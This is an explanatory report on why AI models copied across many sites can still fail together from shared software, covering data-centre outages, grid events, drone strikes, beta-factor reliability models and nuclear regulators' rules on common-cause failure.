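# Physical distribution of AI systems and correlated failure from shared software

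## How AI systems are copied, spread out and backed up

Organisations that depend on an AI system usually run copies of it at several sites, keep spare capacity in case a site goes down, and sometimes buy from more than one supplier. This is called redundancy, which means having more of something than the work needs so that the work can continue when a part breaks. Geographic distribution means running systems at sites far enough apart that no local event can reach them all, which protects against fires, floods and power cuts. Software defects are harder to guard against because the copies usually run the same software, so they share the same defects and may fail together. Engineers call it correlated failure when systems fail together more often than they would if each failed independently.

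In a hypothetical network, ten hospitals all use the same AI model to read chest X-rays. The model flags the images that a radiologist should see first, such as those that suggest a collapsed lung. Each hospital keeps a copy of the model on its own server.

### What a copy contains

A model of this kind is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a number for its strength, called a weight, and the weights determine how the model behaves. A training program sets the weights by showing the network a very large number of examples and adjusting them when the output is wrong. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, describes two main stages of training. Pre-training on huge and varied data gives the model its general knowledge, and post-training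 fits it to a use; one of the report's examples is further training on radiological images. Developing a leading general-purpose model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. No hospital network would pay for that ten times over, so it obtains one model and copies it.

A model's weights are a file that can be copied easily and exactly, so the ten hospitals have identical copies of everything the model learned, including its mistakes. The copies overlook almost the same things, with small variations caused by the chips or by deliberate randomness in the output. Ten radiologists would differ more in what they overlook, even if they had all gone to the same medical school.

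Several more layers lie between the weights and the doctor. Chips do the arithmetic. Serving software loads the weights onto the chips, queues the incoming images and returns the answers. Monitoring software counts requests, delays and error messages. It detects a dead server within seconds, but it raises no alarm about a server that responds promptly and misses collapsed lungs unless somebody compares the server's output with a radiologist's. The last layer is the people who install, supervise and overrule the system.

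A fault in any of these layers can spoil the output of a sound model. In August and September 2025, three overlapping faults degraded the answers of Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, which runs on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google. InfoQ (2025), a news site for software engineers, reported the company's explanation. A routing error affected 16% of requests to one model in the worst hour. A wrong setting on servers with Google's chips corrupted output, and a hidden bug in a compiler, the program that translates code for a chip, affected another model for almost two weeks. The symptoms differed between hardware platforms, but the weights did not cause the problem on any of them. Two hospitals that use identical weights may therefore still differ in ways that matter, and using different weights may not protect them from a fault in a layer they share.

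The control plane is the software that configures, updates and directs traffic to all the machines of a service, at every site. The term comes from network routers, in which the data plane moves packets of data by rules and the control plane makes and distributes those rules. *Control planes and data planes*, from the documentation of Amazon's cloud-computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), applies the same distinction to cloud services, where the data plane does the work and the control plane creates, changes and deletes the resources that do it. Control planes are more complicated and so fail more often. AWS therefore builds data planes that keep running in their existing state when the control plane is down, as its whitepaper *AWS Fault Isolation Boundaries* (2022) explains.

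For the hospitals, the data plane is the ten servers reading X-rays, and the control plane is a central program the IT staff use to install new versions of the model. If that program crashes, the servers keep reading X-rays with the version they have. But even when it works correctly, it will install a bad version on all ten servers if someone gives it one.

### Zones, regions and failover

Cloud companies group their data centres into zones and regions. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, defines an availability zone as one or more data centres with their own power and network. Zones do not share generators or cooling equipment. A region is a group of nearby zones, at least three in Amazon's case, that lie up to about 100 km apart. At that distance a single earthquake, flood or loss of mains power should not strike two zones, yet data still crosses between them in a few milliseconds, so each can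 hold an up-to-date copy. TechChannel, a trade publication, counts 123 Amazon zones in 39 regions.

Besides placing the zones of a region apart, AWS staggers its software updates so that they do not all receive the same change at the same time. When Amazon was planning its second region, in Ireland, its engineers considered a seamless worldwide network with a single storage service reachable from either region. They isolated the regions instead because they saw a risk that errors would spread between them and cause large-scale interruptions, according to *Looking back at 10 years of compartmentalization at AWS* (2018), a post on All Things Distributed, the blog of Amazon's chief technology officer. The distance between the regions was the same under either plan, so whether an error could spread between them depended on the software architecture.

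Failover means moving work from a failed site to one that still runs. AWS's *Data and control planes for routing control* recommends switching sites through the data plane, which is more dependable than the control plane, because the switch has to work during an outage. AWS also advises customers to have spare capacity already running, because starting new machines after a failure depends on the control plane.

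If a burst pipe floods the server room at one hospital, the hospital can send its X-rays to a neighbouring hospital's server and get them back with flags a moment later, provided that server can handle twice the load. Failover of this sort only helps if the second server handles the image better than the first. It will after a flood, but if the fault is a mistake in the model's weights, the second copy will misread the same image in the same way.

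### Places, operators and designs

People use "distributed" to mean three things. Geographic distribution means that a system runs in many places. Organisational distribution means that it runs under many owners or operators, or comes from several developers. The third meaning is that the systems differ in design, for example because separate teams trained separate models on separate data. Engineers call this design diversity when they arrange it on purpose so that the systems do not share faults. Any of the three can occur without the others, as some variants of the hospital network show.

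| Arrangement | Places | Operators | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network runs one model at ten hospitals | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Ten independent hospitals license the same model | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| One network runs two separately trained models in one data centre | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Ten independent hospitals each use a different developer's model | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Ten hospitals that license the same model are less independent than their separate budgets, boards and IT departments suggest, because they all run the same weights. Separate ownership does mean that no one administrator can switch off all ten servers, and that the IT departments may well install an update on different days.

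### Fault, trigger and failure

In everyday speech, "failure" can mean a bug, the moment it takes effect or the damage it does. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes between faults, errors and failures. A fault is a defect in the system, and it can lie dormant for years until some input or condition, which this report calls the trigger, activates it. The activated fault first produces an error, which is a wrong state inside the system. A failure occurs when the service that the user receives departs from correct service, and many errors never lead to one.

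Suppose the hospital model was trained almost entirely on images from two makes of X-ray machine and misses collapsed lungs on images from a third. All ten copies have this fault from the day they are installed, but it causes no failures while the hospitals use only the first two makes. If one hospital buys a machine of the third make, failures occur only there, but they occur at all ten hospitals if the purchasing department switches every machine to that make in the same month.

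Engineers use the term common-mode failure, or common-cause failure, when several systems fail in the same way from one cause. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI might bring about civilisational disaster, distinguishes this from propagation, in which disruption of one service contributes to the failure of another, so that many systems can fail without sharing a weakness. For example, if a flood disables one hospital's server, its X-rays could overload a neighbouring hospital's server, and the combined load could then overwhelm the next. The number of failed servers is not enough to tell which kind of failure occurred.

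"Catastrophic" here means the loss of most or all systems at once, or harm on a comparable scale. For the hospitals, that could be a morning when no server reads anything, or a month when every server misses collapsed lungs. This threshold is well below human extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* cautions that widespread failure does not establish an existential outcome without an explanation of how the disruption becomes permanent despite safeguards and the remaining chances of recovery.

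### The argument for distribution and the objection to it

The case for distribution as a protection against catastrophe has three steps:

1. A catastrophe requires many systems to fail together.
2. Separated systems fail from separate causes.
3. The chance that all of them fail therefore shrinks quickly as their number grows.

If two sites each fail on one day in a hundred, for unrelated reasons, they fail on the same day about once in ten thousand days. Three such sites all fail on the same day about once in a million days. Engineers routinely use this principle for hardware. Avižienis and colleagues note that designers can protect against physical faults by running the same computation through identical channels, on the assumption that hardware components fail independently. *AI in Government*, an essay by prue (2025) on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar argument for AI, that varied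 hardware and geographically spread data centres keep infrastructure failures from growing into a systemic crisis. It also warns that models with similar architectures and overlapping training data could all go wrong together.

That warning is aimed at the second step, because identical software is a single cause of failure present at every site. A power cut at one hospital doesn't affect the supply at another 80 km away, but a blind spot in the model's weights at one is also present at the other. Avižienis and colleagues had already limited the use of identical channels for this reason. They call for separate designs and implementations to protect against design faults that reappear reliably under the same conditions. They allow an exception for elusive faults, which depend on rare combinations of internal state and incoming requests, because returning to an earlier state and trying again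 often works. They think most of the faults left in large, complex software are of this type. That exception is a real argument for identical copies, but it helps little with the X-ray model, which will miss the same lung however often a technician resubmits the image.

Several groups have raised this concern about AI in particular. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) argues that because only a few developers can afford to build leading models, many AI agents (programs that use a model to pursue goals through a series of actions) will probably run on a small number of similar models and share their failure modes, security weaknesses and biases. Bengio and colleagues say that widespread reliance on a few models creates single points of failure. Applications in healthcare, finance and education depend on these models, and a fault in one model can spread to every application that uses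 it. They add that models from separate developers may share vulnerabilities because they seem to process information in similar ways. If so, the ten models in the last row of the table may be equivalent to fewer than ten independent models. The previous edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), found little research on predicting or mitigating single points of failure in AI.

The United Kingdom's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors risks to the financial system as a whole, has named concentration among providers of models and infrastructure as a channel for such risk, according to *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026). A single firm cannot see how many others depend on the same model, and its own controls cannot remove the dependency. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) borrows a distinction from portfolio theory between risk specific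 to one holding, which averages out across many, and risk common to all of them, which does not. A fault in a shared model is a common risk, and redundancy reduces only the specific kind. The paper's numbers are illustrative and do not come from a real deployment, so they support the reasoning but do not measure the size of the risk.

Copies of an AI system that share a fault can seem to confirm each other's errors. If the hospital network sends each doubtful X-ray to another copy for a second opinion, the two copies will nearly always agree. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness*, an explainer on systems made of several AI agents, points out that such agreement may mean only that all the agents are wrong in the same way.

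Writers often call a population of such similar systems a monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) grant that a single crop raises the risk of total crop failure, but do not think a quick analogy with agriculture shows that algorithmic monoculture is bad. They discuss decisions about people in hiring, lending and criminal justice, and doubt that using one algorithm throughout a field raises the risk of systemic exclusion. Their argument does not address how one set of flawed weights reaches ten hospitals, but it is a fair warning against treating the word "monoculture" as evidence of harm. A blight ruins crops only in the fields it reaches, and the X-ray model's blind spot similarly does no harm at a hospital that never buys the third make of machine.

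## What distance between sites protects against

The footprint of a cause is the area, or the set of sites, that it can reach. A burst pipe has a footprint of one server room, while a hurricane's may be several hundred kilometres across. Distance protects two sites from a cause only if they are further apart than its footprint is wide. If the ten hospitals rented space for all their servers in one data centre, one fire could destroy the servers of all ten.

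Kilometres are not always the right measure. The entries below are rough, but they show how much the useful kind of separation varies.

| Cause | Usual footprint | Separation that helps |
|---|---|---|
| Fire | One building | A second building with its own data and login services |
| Cooling failure | The rooms that one cooling plant serves | A separate cooling plant |
| Flood | A river valley or a stretch of coast | Higher ground or another river basin |
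| Cable cut | Every site that relies on the cable | A second cable on another route |
| Grid failure | Anything from a district to a whole interconnected grid | Another grid, or on-site power with enough fuel |
| Seizure | One authority's territory, or all of one company's sites | Another country, and perhaps another owner |
| Military attack | Whatever the attacker can reach and wants to hit | A region outside the conflict |

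### Causes that stay small

A short distance is enough to protect a second site from a fire, but a fire at one site can still disrupt services nationwide. In September 2025, a fire at a South Korean government data centre in Daejeon disrupted about 647 government systems, according to Data Center Frontier's *2025 Data Center Failures* (2026). Emergency services and customs were among the agencies affected. A second building across town would have escaped the fire, but it would have helped only if it could run on its own. An application on an undamaged server still fails if it has to check passwords with a server in the burnt building.

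Cooling failures are similar. In November 2025 a fault in the chiller plant of a data centre near Chicago halted trading for more than 10 hours at CME Group, which runs futures exchanges. Operators usually install a spare chiller, but Data Center Frontier points out that chillers in one plant may share pipes, controls and power feeds, so the spare can fail with the rest.

Two distant sites can lose their connections together if their cables run through the same trench. Separating the cables means giving them routes that share no trench, bridge or exchange. Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk (2026), in *Annual outage analysis 2026*, find that fibre and connectivity failures are becoming more prominent among publicly reported outages and tend to last longer. They work for the Uptime Institute, which certifies and advises data centres.

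Whether machines can be seized depends more on law than on geography. Police who raid one site take the machines there, and they can also raid a second site in the same country. A court order against a company can bind it at every site it runs. In that case, only a copy with another owner, probably in another country, is out of reach.

### The drone strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centres

On 1 March 2026, during the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, Iranian drones hit two of Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Another drone damaged a site in Bahrain when it struck nearby. w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes* (2026) quotes Amazon's status page from the next day, when two of the UAE region's three zones were still badly impaired. The third was working normally, except for some services that depended on the other two. According to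 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*, the fire department at one site shut off both the mains power and the backup generators while it fought the fire. Several large UAE banks, two payments firms and the ride-hailing company Careem reported disruptions.

Amazon's zones have separate power and cooling, which works well against accidents. If each of three zones is down one day in a thousand, for unrelated reasons, two or more will be down on the same day about once in 900 years.

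Zones can't be assumed to fail for unrelated reasons when there is an attacker, because whoever hits one zone probably means to hit the others. If an attack on the region comes once in 50 years and has a two in three chance of disabling each zone, at least two zones go down in 74% of attacks, or about once in 68 years. These numbers are invented, but with any plausible numbers the risk of losing two zones depends almost entirely on how often attacks happen. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* similarly notes that the design allowed for the failure of a single zone but not for a coordinated attack on several.

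Bahrain is a separate Amazon region, several hundred kilometres from the UAE. That distance is ample protection against fire, flood or a local power cut, but both countries were within range of the same drones. Drone activity disrupted the Bahrain region again later in March, as Capacity's *AWS Bahrain outage linked to drone activity* (2026) reported. At the end of April, Amazon expected repairs in the two countries to take several months, according to Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months*. Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it chose the Bahrain site because Amazon hosts work for the US military, a claim Amazon declined to comment on. If that reason is true, a site's exposure depended on its owner and tenants as well as its location.

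Wider separation did work, because the strikes reached only two of Amazon's 39 regions. Amazon told customers to recover their systems in other regions, ideally in Europe. Fortune (2026) noted that the disruption stayed local and limited, whereas earlier Amazon outages involving software had spread around the world. A copy of an AI model in Frankfurt could have taken over completely from one in Dubai, but only if it was already there before the strikes. Amazon advised customers to use remote backups to restore anything they could no longer reach, which helped only those who had made such backups.

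### Sites that share a power grid

At 7:56 a.m. on 22 July 2026, a conductor pulled loose on a 230-kilovolt power line in Northern Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres. Protective equipment isolated the fault within about a twentieth of a second, as it should, and then tried several times to reconnect the line, according to slides from the grid operator PJM and the local utility, Dominion (Wharton 2026, *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*). Short disturbances like this are routine on a power grid.

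The data centres' own protection systems reacted to the change in voltage by disconnecting them from the grid and starting their generators. PJM describes two waves of disconnections. The first took 2,970 megawatts of demand off the grid, which raised the voltage and caused data centres using another 1,099 megawatts to disconnect. Measured across PJM's whole grid, demand fell by about 3,800 megawatts, or 3.8%. In the Reuters report *Massive disconnect of power roiled largest US electric grid*, McLaughlin (2026) cites a sensor company that recorded voltage disturbances as far away as Chicago.

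The disconnections happened in two clusters, in Loudoun and Prince William counties, and no fire could have reached both. But one broken connection on one line caused data centres in both clusters to disconnect within about a minute and a half, because the buildings drew on the same grid and their protection systems had similarly sensitive settings. The second wave was propagation in the sense of the previous section, since the first group of data centres created the disturbance that caused the second to disconnect.

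The servers probably kept running. PJM describes a switch to backup power, and the data centres returned to the grid within half an hour. The event is therefore evidence that a shared grid can make many sites do the same thing at once, but only weak evidence that it can stop their computing. Computing stops only if backup power also fails, which sometimes happens. If one switchover in a hundred fails, a disturbance that makes 300 buildings switch will shut down about three of them.

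A long blackout is worse because every site needs fuel at the same time. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Resiliency will be re-examined, but few will compromise* that Airbus's data centre in Madrid ran critically short of diesel during the Spanish blackout of 2025 because suppliers could not keep up. An AI system with its own power can still fail in a blackout, as robotaxis did when they stalled in San Francisco in December 2025.

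A distance of 40 km between two AI sites in Northern Virginia should keep a single fire from damaging both, but it gives much less protection against trouble on the grid. An operator who wants that protection needs to put one site on a grid that runs separately, such as the one that covers most of Texas.

Changing the settings that make data centres disconnect may be cheaper than moving them. Emanuel Bernabeu, the chair of PJM's operating committee, said that data centres were disconnecting too early and should have stayed connected through a fault that had cleared normally. Grid operators had the same trouble with wind and solar plants, and PJM approved voluntary guidelines for those in 2019. Smaller versions of the July event, of about 1,500 megawatts each, had already occurred in July 2024 and February 2025. Patel (2026), in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*,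 reports that PJM and NERC, the body that sets reliability standards for North American grids, sent separate proposals to the federal energy regulator in November. PJM expects NERC's minimum requirements for staying connected through disturbances to come in 2027. Such rules would reduce the number of data centres that disconnect after a line fault.

### Why training sites may have less backup

Some large sites for training AI models have less backup power than an ordinary data centre, partly because no customer is waiting for an immediate result. Developers save the state of a training run at intervals, so after a power cut they can restart from the last save and lose only the work done since. Cost is another reason. Lawrence says full emergency power for a campus of more than 100 megawatts often costs tens of millions of dollars, not counting the labour of testing the engines and supplying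 the fuel. Developers racing to train the best model have also cared more about speed.

Donnellan and colleagues say that some large training sites were built quickly, with designs resembling cryptocurrency mines and fairly low resilience, though more recent sites seem to be better protected. Lawrence expects most builders to pay for resilience because the chips cost far more than the power equipment and are expensive to leave idle. Applied Digital, which hosted cryptocurrency miners and now builds AI data centres, lost more than $60 million of production to outages in early 2024.

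Meta's *Fast Solutions, Lasting Impact* (2025) describes this trade-off. To add capacity quickly, Meta put up large tents of metal and stretched membrane. Its older buildings draw power through two sets of switching equipment, but a tent has only one. The second supply kept servers running through two serious failures. In 2022 an explosion and fire at a substation cut one supply to a data centre for two days, and in 2023 transformers at another data centre overheated and took three months to restore. Meta's engineers say failures of that severity would be catastrophic for a tent. In 2025 Meta switched off one data centre after an excavator damaged a power pole.

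Meta plans around failure domains, groups of equipment likely to fail together because they share a connection or a resource. In Meta's example region, each domain holds between 1.5 and 3 megawatts of servers. The region has enough spare capacity to lose one domain without users noticing, but losing two at once will probably bring down the whole region. A tent contains ten domains, or 30 megawatts, all behind the same switching equipment.

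The engineers trace how a small fault could grow from there:

1. One switch fails and stops the fans and pumps, so the whole tent shuts down. In some regions that is about a quarter of capacity.
2. If the tent housed enough of the core services, the region loses its control plane and fails.
3. The loss of a region may be more than the shared storage of several linked regions, which Meta calls a megaregion, can tolerate. Training then stops throughout the megaregion.

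Careful placement can interrupt this sequence. The region's control software depends on a data store with five replicas, three of which must be running for it to work. Engineers could put each replica behind a different switch in the tent. That would protect the store if a switch failed, but losing the tent would take out all five replicas. If they spread the replicas over the region's four buildings, one building has to hold two. Losing that building leaves three, so the store keeps working but would stop if another replica went offline, even for an update.

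Meta can move many ordinary services to another region when a building fails, but a large training run is much harder to move. It divides one calculation among thousands of chips, which need very fast links because they constantly exchange results. Lawrence therefore considers spreading work over distant sites unworkable as a protection for training, at least with current model designs. Moving the run would also require a similar number of idle chips elsewhere, and no developer keeps that many in reserve.

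Meta runs training jobs across several buildings and even regions, but this adds computing power without adding redundancy. If a job needs four buildings and each is available 99% of the time, independently of the others, all four are available at once only about 96% of the time. A failure at a training campus delays the next model, but finished models keep running at other sites that already have copies of their weights.

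### How many outages have physical causes

The Uptime Institute publishes the best regular figures on outages, though they are not a count of all outages. Donnellan and colleagues draw on a survey from February and March 2026 with more than 450 data-centre operators among its respondents. Asked for the most common cause of their IT service outages, 23% named networking, 21% power, 18% IT systems or software, 10% outside suppliers such as cloud companies, and 8% cooling. Another 19% had no such outages. Excluding that group, about 35% named power or cooling and about 22% named IT systems or software.

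The rest is hard to assign because a network can fail from a cut cable or a wrong setting, and a cloud supplier can fail for any reason. The answer also depends on what counts as an outage. Power is the leading cause of failures of the data centre itself in Uptime's surveys year after year. According to APMdigest's summary of the 2025 edition, IT and networking problems caused 23% of the outages with a real impact in 2024. Uptime estimates that human error contributes to about nine in ten outages, whatever category they fall under.

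Uptime acknowledges weaknesses in its data. Respondents are anonymous, and their answers vary with their jobs. Uptime's separate tally of publicly reported outages, 122 of them in 2025, relies on news and social media reports, whose accuracy it rates as poor.

The percentages don't account for how widely each outage spread, which is a more serious limitation for studying correlated failure. A chiller that fails in one building and a faulty update that stops servers on every continent can each count as one respondent's outage. Software could therefore cause a minority of all outages but most of those that affect many distant sites at once.

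## How one shared cause limits the value of more sites

When a system runs at more than a few sites, nearly all the remaining risk of total failure comes from a cause that can make every site fail, even if that cause is rare.

### The shared-cause formula

Suppose the hospital network runs its X-ray model at n sites. On any given day, each site has probability s of going down from a local cause, such as a burst pipe, independently of the other sites. One shared cause, such as a bad update, takes down every site at once with probability c.

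All the sites can be down on the same day in two ways. The shared cause may strike, with probability c. If it does not, which has probability 1 − c, every site may still fail on its own, with probability s multiplied by itself n times. The all-fail rate, which is the probability that every site is down on the same day, is the sum of the two:

all-fail rate = c + (1 − c)sⁿ

Suppose local trouble at any one site has probability s = 0.01 and the shared cause has probability c = 0.0001. Local trouble is then a hundred times as common as the shared cause.

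| Sites | All-fail rate | All sites down about once in | The same with no shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0101 | 99 days | 100 days |
| 2 | 0.0002 | 13.7 years | 27.4 years |
| 3 | 0.000101 | 27.1 years | 2,700 years |
| 10 | 0.0001 | 27.4 years | 270 quadrillion years |

Adding a second site makes a total outage about fifty times rarer, and adding a third cuts the remaining rate by about half. The next seven sites together reduce it by only 1%. A network with three sites would benefit far more from making the shared cause rarer than from adding sites, since halving c would nearly halve the all-fail rate.

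The two parts of the formula are about equal when sⁿ equals c, which happens when n is log c divided by log s. In this example, n is two sites. If the shared cause were a hundred times rarer, at one day in a million, n would be three. Less reliable sites justify a larger number. If each site were down one day in ten and the shared cause kept its original rate, n would be four.

In practice, nobody knows c very well. A network with the numbers above has an 83% chance of no failure from the shared cause in its first five years, so five years without one is weak evidence that c is small. The formula also treats s and c as fixed, but a model's chance of failure varies from one input to the next.

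### The beta-factor model

Reliability engineers usually express the same relationship using β, the share of a component's failures that come from causes it shares with the rest of its group. If Q is the component's total probability of failure, the probability of a shared failure is βQ and that of an independent one is (1 − β)Q. Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, call this model one of the oldest for common-cause failure. Like the formula above, it assumes that a shared cause takes down the whole group.

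In the example, Q is about 0.0101 and c is 0.0001, so β is about 0.01. The rate at which all sites fail together cannot drop below βQ, so adding sites can make total failure at most 1/β times rarer than the failure of a single site. That limit is a factor of 100 when β is 0.01 and only a factor of 2 when β is 0.5, however many sites there are.

Much of the work on β comes from nuclear power. *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability*, which Idaho National Laboratory prepared and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in June 2026, estimates the probability that a digital system that starts the injection of emergency cooling water is unavailable. The probability is 1.7 in a million with β at 0.01, 19 in a million at 0.1, and 42 in a million at 0.2. It grows roughly in proportion to β, as it would if shared causes account for most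 of the remaining risk. The analysts assumed these values of β because they lacked data on common-cause failures in digital nuclear systems.

### Estimating β for hardware and for software

For hardware, analysts can estimate β by counting failures. If a group of plants recorded 200 pump failures and 10 of them occurred in events that disabled every pump at a plant, β would be about 0.05. A Norwegian handbook for the offshore oil and gas industry, summarised in the NRC review, gives 0.03 for hardwired safety logic, 0.05 for programmable safety systems and 0.07 for standard industrial controllers. Even these values rest partly on expert judgement.

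Such figures don't apply to identical software, because software doesn't wear out. Two pumps of the same make wear at slightly different rates and seldom break in the same hour. Copies of a program have the same defects from the start, so the main element of chance is when something triggers a defect. β for identical software therefore depends largely on whether the copies encounter the trigger at the same time.

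The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the power industry, assigns a probability of 1 to a failure from such a defect once the trigger has occurred. It reports that engineers generally think nobody can assign a probability to the underlying errors, because each is specific to one design, but that risk analysts estimate one anyway from data, models and judgement.

When there are too few failures to count, analysts can estimate β by grading a system's defences instead. Shorthill and colleagues grade a reactor's emergency shutdown system on eight factors, including redundancy, testing and safety culture, from A (poor) to E (ideal). Each grade is worth a set number of points, and β is the total divided by a constant.

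The shutdown system has four divisions, which are separate sets of equipment that do the same job. Each contains two processors that compare sensor readings with safety limits. For the hardware of these eight processors, β is 0.045. The processors have the best grade for physical separation, and with the worst grade β would roughly double to 0.092.

For the software on the same eight processors, β is 0.429. Shorthill and colleagues dropped physical separation from the software scale because distance helps only if it changes the conditions under which the copies run. They graded the similarity of the copies' inputs instead, and gave the most weight to this and to software diversity. All eight processors run the same program, so they get the worst grade for diversity, and that grade contributes more than half of β. With the best grade, β would have been 0.19.

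Some causes affect only one division. The two processors in a division receive the same sensor readings, so an unusual reading could make both fail while the other six keep working. Shorthill and colleagues therefore give each division its own β, which is 0.568 for software. This and the β of 0.429 for all eight processors add up to 0.997, so only 0.3% of software failures are confined to a single processor, compared with 83% of hardware failures.

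These results depend heavily on assumptions. Shorthill and colleagues expected identical programs to fail together, so they raised the maximum β from 0.3 for hardware to 0.999 for software and chose the weights accordingly. They also took the overall probability of a software failure from a model. The β of 0.429 is therefore a careful estimate based on these engineers' beliefs about identical software, not independent evidence for those beliefs. The NRC review makes a similar criticism of a related Idaho study, whose assumed β values limit its use in licensing.

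EPRI proposes 0.05 for digital components in general, much lower than 0.429. It drew this figure from pooled data and applies it only where a plant has already shown that it has dealt with systematic errors. At 0.05, redundancy can make a total failure up to 20 times rarer than the failure of one component, but at 0.429 the limit is 2.3 times.

### Why pairwise correlation is not enough

β is hard to estimate, and measuring how often pairs of systems fail together cannot replace it. Pairwise correlation is zero when the failures of two systems are unrelated and 1 when the systems always fail together. Knowing this correlation for every pair in a group is not enough to calculate the all-fail rate.

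System X fails if one fair coin lands heads, and system Y fails if a second fair coin does. Whether a third system, Z, fails depends on the other two. The table shows two possible rules for Z, and each row has a probability of 1/4.

| X | Y | Z, if it fails when exactly one of the others does | Z, if it fails when both or neither of the others do |
|---|---|---|---|
| works | works | works | fails |
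| works | fails | fails | works |
| fails | works | fails | works |
| fails | fails | works | fails |

Under both rules, each system fails half the time, and any two fail together in one row out of four. Two independent systems would fail together just as often, so every pairwise correlation is zero. But all three systems never fail together under the first rule, while they do a quarter of the time under the second. If Z had its own coin, all three would fail together one-eighth of the time.

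The first rule is not necessarily safer. Two of the three systems fail in three rows out of four, so a hospital that relied on majority vote would usually get the wrong answer.

Real systems do not follow such neat rules, but ordinary shared causes can have the same effect. Suppose ten hospitals each have a server that goes down on one day in 100, counting every cause. In one case, a fault in the model they share takes down all ten servers on one day in 10,000. In another, no single cause affects more than two hospitals, but each of the 45 pairs has its own shared technician, whose mistakes take down both servers on one day in 10,000.

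The chance that any two given hospitals are down together is the same in both versions, but the chance that all ten are down is about one in 10,000 with the shared model and less than one in a quadrillion with the shared technicians. Finding the chance that all the systems in a group fail together requires either measuring it for the whole group, as researchers have done with some AI models, or knowing what the systems share and how many of them each shared cause can affect.

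### The effective number of systems

Pairwise correlation is enough to show how much an average over many systems will vary. If n systems fail independently, the variance of the fraction that is down is the variance for a single system divided by n. If every pair has a correlation of ρ, the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)ρ. A group of correlated systems therefore varies as much as a smaller group of independent ones, whose size is the effective number:

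effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

One hundred systems with a correlation of 0.3 have an effective number of 100 divided by 30.7, or about 3.3. Ten such systems already have an effective number of 2.7, and adding more can never raise it above 1/0.3, or about 3.33. Someone who averages the estimates of many models can use the effective number to work out how much noise the averaging removes. With a correlation of 0.3, most of the benefit comes from the first few models.

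The effective number of independent systems is the wrong figure for estimating the chance that every system fails at once. Suppose each of the 100 systems fails 1% of the time. Treating them as 3.3 independent systems puts that chance at less than one in three million. But if the correlation comes from a single cause that takes down every system, about 30% of each system's failures are shared, and the chance is about one in 330.

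The error can be just as serious when the correlation looks negligible. In the example with s at 0.01 and c at 0.0001, the correlation between any two sites is only about 0.01, and ten sites have an effective number of 9.2. Yet all ten are down together about as often as two independent sites would be. The correlation hardly affects the average, but it comes entirely from the days when every site is down.

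### How nuclear regulators treat identical software

Nuclear regulators worried about shared causes before safety systems ran on software. In early 1969 the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, asked reactor manufacturers to examine their designs for common-mode failures. The NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), which guides staff who review digital safety systems, lists conditions that may leave a system open to common-cause failure, including identical copies of software in redundant divisions, identical requirements or designs, and connections between divisions that the designers overlooked.

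The NRC's traditional approach avoids estimating c. Its staff consider that the usual methods of design analysis cannot predict how likely a shared failure is, but that its effects can still be analysed. The applicant therefore assumes that the failure has happened, often during another emergency, and works out whether the plant would remain safe. The analysis must also cover faults that start safety equipment when it isn't needed.

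In 2022 the agency's senior staff official asked the commissioners to let applicants use estimates of risk as well. Dorman (2022), in *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*, wanted this to include the option of having no diverse automatic backup. The commissioners approved the change, with edits, in NRC's *SRM-SECY-22-0076* (2023). The resulting policy has four points:

1. The applicant assesses the plant's defences against common-cause failure, in as much depth as the risk from the digital system warrants.
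2. The applicant analyses each failure it has postulated, using realistic assumptions about the plant, estimates of risk, or both.
3. The applicant shows that it can reasonably prevent the failure or limit its effects, or that the failure adds little to the plant's risk. Otherwise it must provide a diverse backup that is unlikely to fail from the same cause.
4. The main control room has displays and manual controls for the most important safety functions, and these must be independent of the digital system and different from it. The applicant may propose another approach if the plant is equally safe.

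An applicant can use diversity to rule out a common-cause failure only if each of the two different programs can do the whole job alone. The programs also may not share a power supply, memory or communications equipment whose failure could stop the safety system from working. The NRC applies the same principle to maintenance tools, because one faulty tool could damage both programs.

Testing can also rule out a shared software failure, but only if the tests cover every possible combination and sequence of inputs and every path through the program. A simple device can meet this standard, but the hospitals' X-ray model could not. The number of possible million-pixel images in 256 shades of grey has about 2.4 million digits.

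The NRC also considers methods such as a watchdog timer that does not depend on the system's software and puts equipment into a safe state when something goes wrong. Like the hospitals' monitoring software, a simple timer would detect a frozen server but not a wrong answer.

Under the guidance, a human operator can serve as a backup if the operator has enough time to act and the manual controls do not depend on the failed equipment. A radiologist who can read the X-rays in order of arrival, without the model's flags, would qualify, unless the images reached the radiologist only through the server that runs the model.

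Branch Technical Position 7-19 is guidance, so applicants do not have to comply with it. In December 2025 the NRC proposed adding a short requirement to its regulations. The NRC's *Incorporation by Reference of Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Standard 603-2018* (2025) would require designers to address any common-cause failure that could degrade or defeat a safety system. They could choose how to do so, and the risk-based options from 2023 would remain. The NRC is separately re-examining its regulations under a May 2025 presidential order, so the requirements may change again.

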